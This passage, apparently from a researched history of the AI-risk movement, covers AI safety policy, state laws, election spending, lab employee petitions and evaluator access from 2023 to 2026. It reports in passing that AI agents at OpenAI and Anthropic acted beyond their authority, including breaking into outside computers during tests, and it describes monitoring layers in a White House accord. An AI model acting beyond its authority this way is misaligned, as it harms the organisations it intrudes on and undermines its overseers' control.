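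The community therefore seems to have helped create more competitors, run by people who worry more about the danger than their likely replacements would have. If the model is right, the extra competitors matter more than their leaders' concern, and Anthropic's weaker promises since February 2026 fit that conclusion. But a single leading lab run by people who didn't believe in the danger might have used a long lead to go faster.

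Company archives hold some of the missing evidence. Google's plans from 2021 and 2022 would show whether it meant to release LaMDA, and DeepMind's early correspondence would show who else had offered it money. Researchers could also test RLHF's commercial value by training copies of one model with and without it, at equal cost, and asking users which they would pay for. It is much harder to find out how careful Google would have been without a serious rival.

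## What has the movement won from governments since 2022?

Since 2022 the AI-risk community has helped create government institutes that test advanced models, state laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans, and a stricter code in the European Union. It has won no federal law in the United States, where President Trump revoked the one executive order that made developers report on their largest models.

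### What changed in 2023

The community had [kept its distance from government](Why did it keep its distance from government until 2022?) partly because its members expected nobody there to listen. ChatGPT let ministers and voters try AI for themselves, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model.

Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The signatories asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. No lab paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, which became xAI, two weeks before the letter came out.

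Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought six months was far too little. On 29 March, TIME published his article demanding an indefinite worldwide halt. The next day, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the briefing room laughed.

The extinction statement of 30 May was harder to dismiss. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research and campaign group, had kept it to one sentence that proposed no policy, so the heads of the three main labs could sign it alongside Hinton and Bengio. Like the research letter of 2015, it did not commit its signatories to anything. But Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who had met the three lab heads six days earlier, replied publicly that his government was looking at the matter very carefully.

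Polls also showed public support for regulation. In early April 2023, 69 percent of the more than 20,000 American adults YouGov polled supported a six-month pause. In Britain, the share of people who told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in its next survey, Transformer reported. But respondents could support a pause without giving anything up, and few people then chose a candidate because of AI. Politicians could conclude that regulating AI was politically safe, but not that voters would punish them for failing to do so.

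### Licences or a halt

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable models. In July, researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, universities and think tanks proposed safety standards for frontier models, a register to keep regulators informed, and possibly licences. These moderates wanted development to continue under supervision.

Other groups wanted AI development to stop. PauseAI, which a Dutch software entrepreneur started in 2023, organised protests. ControlAI lobbied members of parliament in London. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2024 it made public persuasion its main work.

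A licence is useful only if an examiner can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. MIRI thinks nobody can do this for a superintelligence, so a licensed lab could still build a lethal one. The moderates thought a demand for a halt would achieve nothing, while an agency with trained staff and access to the models could enforce stricter rules later.

In October 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI start-up Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel Alfour accused the moderates of dishonesty. In their essay *Lying Is Cowardice, Not Strategy*, they argued that many people in AI safety privately thought the AI race should stop but publicly backed milder measures, such as responsible scaling policies, because these seemed realistic. They said this led officials to underestimate how worried the experts were and made anyone who asked for a halt look like a crank.

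Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea of scaling policies, wrote the same week that a world united on reducing the risk would do better to enforce a long global pause, with limits on making some kinds of computer hardware. He supported scaling policies because companies might accept them in the world as it was. He said this openly on LessWrong, but few ministers read it. Recommending a compromise isn't lying, but an official who hears only the compromise can't know that the adviser would prefer something much stricter. There is no public record of how often officials heard only the compromise in private meetings.

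The two camps also disagree about whom to recruit. The writer Anton Leicht has argued that crude slogans would come to dominate a mass movement, and that it would associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters", according to Transformer. PauseAI's American branch accepts anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. Landau-Taylor adds that the coalition can't agree on foreign policy either, since some members want export controls to keep the West ahead of China and others want a treaty with China.

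### Eight results

| Measure | What developers must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | Nothing by law; they let it test models by agreement | Renamed the AI Security Institute; still testing |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Nothing by law; testing by agreement | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 |
| Biden's executive order (October 2023) | Tell the government about very large training runs and safety-test results | Repealed in January 2025 |
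| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut a model down, hire auditors | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | Enacted |
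| EU code of practice (July 2025) | Assess and reduce severe risks, allow outside evaluation, report incidents | In use as a voluntary way to meet binding duties |

The community's influence is easiest to trace in the British institute, because members of the community ran it. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, warned in April 2023 against a race to "God-like AI". In June Sunak's government put him in charge of the £100 million task force that became the institute. Geoffrey Irving, the safety researcher who had argued for scaling at DeepMind, later led the institute's research. Christiano took a similar post at the American institute. Britain would probably have set up some AI body after ChatGPT anyway, but other officials probably would not have started by testing for biological weapons and loss of control. Several other countries have copied the institute, so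 it has spread more widely than most of the community's ideas.

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND, the think tank Jason Matheny led, had helped draft the reporting rules in Biden's executive order on AI. Landau-Taylor notes that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10.5 million that year for AI governance work, to spend at Matheny's discretion. The White House already had voluntary promises from seven companies by July, so it would probably have issued an order without RAND. RAND more likely influenced the order's details.

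The order's reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No company was known to have trained a model that large in October 2023. The order is no longer in force, but the same threshold appears in SB 1047, SB 53 and the main bill now before Congress.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored California's SB 1047, meaning that it helped write and promote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group of academics instead (Broadband Breakfast, *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi’s House Seat*, 2025). That defeat led to SB 53, also written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, whose sponsors on the bill included two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. SB 1047 would have mandated safeguards and made developers liable for some harms, while SB 53 "merely requires" published frameworks and a way to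 report incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely* (2025). In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames lobbying by the technology industry for also weakening SB 53.

In New York, Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and computer scientist, wrote the RAISE Act with a state senator. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois followed the same pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

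The EU's AI Act set binding duties for the most capable models, and independent experts drafted a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, whose research centre grew out of Bostrom's Oxford institute, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Under the Act's timetable, from August 2026 the European Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

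The best argument that these laws would not exist without the movement is that before 2023 hardly anyone outside the AI-risk community lobbied for rules on models that might help to kill thousands of people. Other groups campaign for different rules, such as parents for rules on chatbots, actors for rules on copied voices, and privacy groups for rules on data.

### From promise to legal duty

These laws build on the safety frameworks that Anthropic introduced and other labs later promised governments they would write. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also [protects whistleblowers](Have employees' collective protests changed what the labs do?). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

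California's SB 53 requires the labs to keep a published framework but lets each company decide what it contains. A developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published rules, but it may change or drop even the strictest of them if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as the law allowed.

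The penalty is also small, at up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earns in about eight minutes at its latest quarterly rate. The EU code is more demanding because it prescribes much of what a framework must contain, and the Commission can judge whether a company's framework is good enough.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, in California's first big case against a lab. *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These are old legal claims that don't require an AI-specific law. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive, so voluntary promises can create legal risk even where no statute requires them.

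Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. The company replied that Bonta had singled it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled yet.

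Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for further laws, including safety and security standards and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state wants to close a gap in federal oversight. Two years earlier, Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of these features.

### The fight over who may regulate

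Much of the industry wants a single, lighter federal rule that would override the state laws, an approach lawyers call preemption. Its first attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge them in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law, but the White House could put pressure on Republican legislators. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable". The bill, which closely resembled SB 53, had passed a house committee with no votes against it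 and then died in the senate. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting senator from his own party in June by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing such an override.

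### Buying a Congress

By then both sides were also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, started in August 2025 and raised more than $125 million that year. Its main donors were Greg Brockman of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* describes the network's candidates as opponents of a patchwork of state rules.

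Public First, its main opponent, supports stricter regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that the group's political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. The movement's largest electoral effort therefore relied on one of the companies the movement wants to regulate.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
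|---|---|---|
| Spent on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled | 10 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The success rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its support.

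Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in June. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost. His defeat was a warning to other legislators that regulating AI could lose them an election. It also hurt the winning side, because OpenAI's employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

The movement did better in November. Wiener won the San Francisco House seat of former speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047 and endorsed his rival, according to Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The same article covers Leading the Future's worst defeat, in which committees linked to the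 network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points.

Democrats won almost everywhere, but Public First can't take much credit. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely withdrawn from supporting candidates directly in most general elections. Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. But many were angry about data centres, the huge computer halls that use local power and water, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. The movement has gained these voters as allies against a common opponent, although they may not care whether an AI model could escape human control.

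Campaign spending didn't reliably win politicians' support on AI policy either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

### What Congress might pass

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican House members.

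The most likely vehicle is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 to replace their draft. It would require developers above the 10^26 threshold to report incidents and hire independent auditors. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No state law described above gives an official that power, but a secretary who wanted to win a race with China might never use it.

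The bill originally barred states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that on 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. The revision matters to the movement almost as much as the emergency power, because it would stop a weak federal law from overriding SB 53.

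Supporters of a halt also have a bill, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass.

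The bill also runs into the definition problem that Sotala and Yampolskiy described in 2013. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that this already includes models on sale, and a company could argue for years that no system qualifies.

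### The White House accord

Six days later, on 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control:

- technical monitoring of models during training and use, including checks that they don't hack other systems
- an internal team to test whether that monitoring works
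- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose a friendly examiner and an easy test. The accord required little sacrifice, since no signatory had to delay a model or give up a customer. It does a little better at extending outside checks to companies with poor safety grades. Meta and xAI had the lowest grades of the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, and both have now accepted in principle that outsiders should check their work.

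In June Trump had also set up a voluntary process for labs to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process revives part of what Biden's order had made mandatory.

### Was licensing the wrong thing to ask for?

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, objects to the community's preference for central control. In 2025 she borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between societies that progress through open-ended trial and error and those that let an authority choose the way forward. Toner worried that many favourite AI-safety policies take the second approach. For example, an agency that decides who may build AI could protect the existing labs from competitors, and whoever captured it would control a very powerful technology. Her argument is close to Hayek's, although she takes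 the dangers of AI much more seriously than the extropians did.

Supporters of licensing can answer with Bostrom's point from 2002 that trial and error only works if people survive the errors. A rule that starts at 10^26 operations would also exempt nearly every programmer and company. This exemption answers the complaint about innovation better than the complaint about power. An agency would have to rely heavily on the labs to tell it what a safe model looks like, and Altman, who asked for licences in 2023, ran the company best placed to get one.

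Toner told a Senate subcommittee in 2024 that she wanted transparency rules, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. The state laws are much closer to that list than to Altman's licensing proposal. They are harder to abuse than licensing, but they let the company that built a dangerous model decide whether to release it.

### Will a convinced government race?

Landau-Taylor thinks the whole effort will backfire. In January 2025 he predicted that if campaigners persuade Washington that AI will decide humanity's future, the government will fund the research for military purposes instead of regulating AI to a halt, and the same researchers will move to military labs. He says the government has funded military research on every powerful technology it took seriously in the past century.

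There is some evidence for this. Biden's officials took the risk seriously, and in October 2024 Biden also told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "we will only encourage superintelligence". But Trump is a poor example of a president convinced of the risk. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* observed that he seemed not to know "superintelligence" has a specific meaning. He preferred the word because he thought "artificial" sounds fake. He wants to go faster because he expects an industrial boom, an idea he could have got from any AI company. The politicians who talk most about extinction, such as Sanders and Casar, want to ban superintelligence.

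The historical record is also more mixed than Landau-Taylor allows. The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War, and President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and didn't want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill millions of people. So a government can give up a weapon once it decides that having it makes the country less safe, but the United States did this only after more than 25 years of building one. A campaign that convinces officials only that AI is powerful will probably produce the race Landau-Taylor predicts. Officials will hold back only if they also believe that their own side could lose control of AI.

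## Have employees' collective protests changed what the labs do?

While campaigners lobbied governments, employees of the labs began to protest together, and by 2026 they were appealing to the US government too. Their open letter of June 2024 helped get whistleblower protection into Californian law. More than 1,300 people signed a second letter in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that summer, but mainly because their AI agents had got out of control.

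### What staff can threaten, and what holds them back

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and every lab wants to hire them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Dario Amodei on how he uses this to pressure Anthropic's rivals. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, but rivals may respond anyway.

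Employees also know about failed tests and hurried reviews that outsiders never see, and they can threaten to leave together. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff made that threat in November 2023 and got Sam Altman back within days. But they were supporting their chief executive and Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, advantages that staff who protest about safety rarely have.

The employees also have a lot to lose, since much of their pay is in shares. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can reveal, and a company with thousands of employees can replace a few dozen. Replacing them may soon get easier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that by June Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its own software. If AI takes over more of the research, threats to resign will be less effective just when researchers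 think the danger is greatest.

Protesting in large numbers isn't enough to give employees much power either. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter against the Pentagon's demands for military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Both companies later signed agreements with the Pentagon.

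### Thirteen signatures and four demands

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the labs knew things about the risks that they had little duty to share, and that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Much of what worried them was legal. They asked the companies to promise four things:

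1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that an employee has already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let employees raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

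The signatories accepted that once the anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go to the public.

Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who were still at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to give his name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

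OpenAI had [dropped its ban on criticism by former staff](What have safety staff achieved inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind?) two weeks earlier, so it had already met part of the first demand. It later became the first major lab to publish its whistleblowing policy. No major lab is known to have accepted the fourth demand, which would have taken the most control from the companies. In September 2024 William Saunders, one of the signatories, testified to the same Senate subcommittee as Helen Toner.

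California's SB 53 then turned some of the demands into law. It forbids developers of frontier models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The signatories were not solely responsible, because California's legislators were already working on SB 1047, which also had whistleblower clauses, when the letter came out. But SB 53 directly addresses their complaint about risks that are legal.

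SB 53 still protects much less than they wanted. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who finds a problem may have to rely on older laws. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and responsible people within the company, but not reports to journalists or independent experts.

The gap became important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, attribute their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. If they are right, SB 53 probably didn't protect them, because an evaluator such as METR is not a public authority, though it is the kind of independent organisation the 2024 signatories had in mind. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*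 (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill in May 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers. More than a year later, a coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) still listed whistleblower protections among the measures deserving Congress's attention. The coalition cited whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to act, but did not include the protections in its minimum demands.

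### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to back work with other countries on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It made no requests of their employers. The employees wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

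AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" AI as controlling when developers may build systems above a given level of ability. The signatories did not ask for pacing to start immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of them wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

Employees could hardly create that option from inside their companies. A researcher can ask their own company to wait, but not its competitors, and a private agreement between rivals to slow down could break competition law. A government can bind every company at once and check that they comply. The Trump administration was already holding back individual models, with few published rules. That summer Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The signatories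 wanted a more deliberate and international approach.

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (a sponsor of SB 53) helped to organise the letter. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) calls the letter orchestrated, which is one of [several such charges against the movement](Why has the movement become a political target, and are the charges fair?).

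By November the letter had 1,386 signatories, according to Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the evening it came out:

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
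| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

LinkedIn is only a rough guide to a company's size, but the differences between companies in the share of employees who signed are large. Many Meta employees also signed, while xAI's were notably absent. Senior people were much more likely to sign than employees overall. They included Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of safety and alignment.

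The signatories' views differed more than the list suggests. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights a comment by Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

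Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording was far too soft. The signatories began by saying that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. thezvi shared some of his regret but defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures. That is probably true, so the number of signatures shows wide support for being able to slow down but doesn't show how many signatories want to slow down now.

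### A resignation and an essay

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (International Business Times, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). A few years earlier, an employee who said this about their own company might have expected to lose their job.

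Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. This makes it hard to accuse him of promoting the company's stock. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do later. His resignation is therefore good evidence of how frightened some researchers are, but not of misconduct.

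Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that the industry had to slow the pace at which it improves AI. He proposed three steps, listed in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*:

- Independent evaluators get the same access to a lab as its employees. Anthropic would do this on its own.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with governments involved where necessary.
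- Democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Altman agreed and promised evaluators similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the danger that worried Coxon, since a lab can lose control of a model it has never released.

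CNBC links the essay to the departure of worried researchers. Amodei gave two other reasons, that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents had recently misbehaved. Given its length, the essay was probably under way before Coxon resigned, though his posts ensured that people were paying attention.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

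### Have the evaluators got in?

Anthropic made a poor start. The first embedded evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September, professional evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a lab they do other significant business with. More than 200 people signed that letter, Pielemeier reports, but few of them had signed the employees' letter. The two groups wanted similar things but had organised separately.

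Anthropic did better in October. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports, though it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information such as customer data. METR may tell the public what kind of information was removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Anthropic also encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

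This largely keeps Amodei's promise, on a small scale. Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". METR's researchers also lack the backing of a regulator that bank examiners have, and are there because Anthropic lets them in.

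OpenAI has kept less of its promise. Under the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November, Apollo Research has six people there for four months. METR will examine one large training run, although it had also asked to investigate internal incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit, has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish what it learns about models OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

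Even full access has limits. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to tell from a test how a model will behave in other settings.

### What caused the pauses?

In 2026 AI agents at both companies repeatedly acted beyond their authority, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies then stopped several kinds of work:

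| When | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: some training of its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The July breach and the need for stronger controls |
| August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its own incidents |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | A new incident during training |
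| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Associated Press instead linked OpenAI's September pause to earlier incidents, but in both accounts the agents' behaviour prompted the pause.

Altman said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). thezvi already mentioned a partial pause the day after the employees published their letter, so the letter is very unlikely to have caused it. A comparison with Anthropic also suggests this. Anthropic's employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, but OpenAI, which had the more serious breach, stopped more of its work.

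Internal rules probably affected what the companies did after the incidents. OpenAI's safety policy commits it to halt development of a model in the highest danger category until it has better controls. This gave managers a reason to hold back work on GPT-6.1 Astra before they were certain it was in that category. Staff probably mattered most in the decision on Astra, but they influenced it by doing their jobs. No public evidence shows that a petition or a threat to resign contributed.

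Protest may still have made the September decisions easier. After Coxon's posts and Amodei's essay, a lab that carried on as normal would have looked reckless, and one that paused had less reason to fear ridicule. Only internal messages from those weeks could show how much this affected the decisions.

### When the company signs too

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* at once, but neither promised to change the speed of its own work. Anthropic wrote that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote more vaguely that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

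The labs seem to have absorbed these protests more than they were changed by them. The 2024 signatories asked for things the labs could have granted the next day, and the labs granted only some of them. The 2026 request went to the government, so the companies could agree without giving anything up. A staff petition is also harder to use against a chief executive who has signed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race.

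The endorsements may still be useful to people who want a law. IFP, a Washington think tank, took up the employees' request and recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Officials can no longer dismiss the idea as one that only the labs' enemies want. Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also proposes principles for legislation and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. Anthropic's endorsement will have meant something if the company spends money and political goodwill on a law that would slow it down.

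A public promise also gives employees a standard to hold their company to. In the week he left OpenAI, Balesni saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full. He asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, and nobody had a good answer.

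## Why has the movement become a political target, and are the charges fair?

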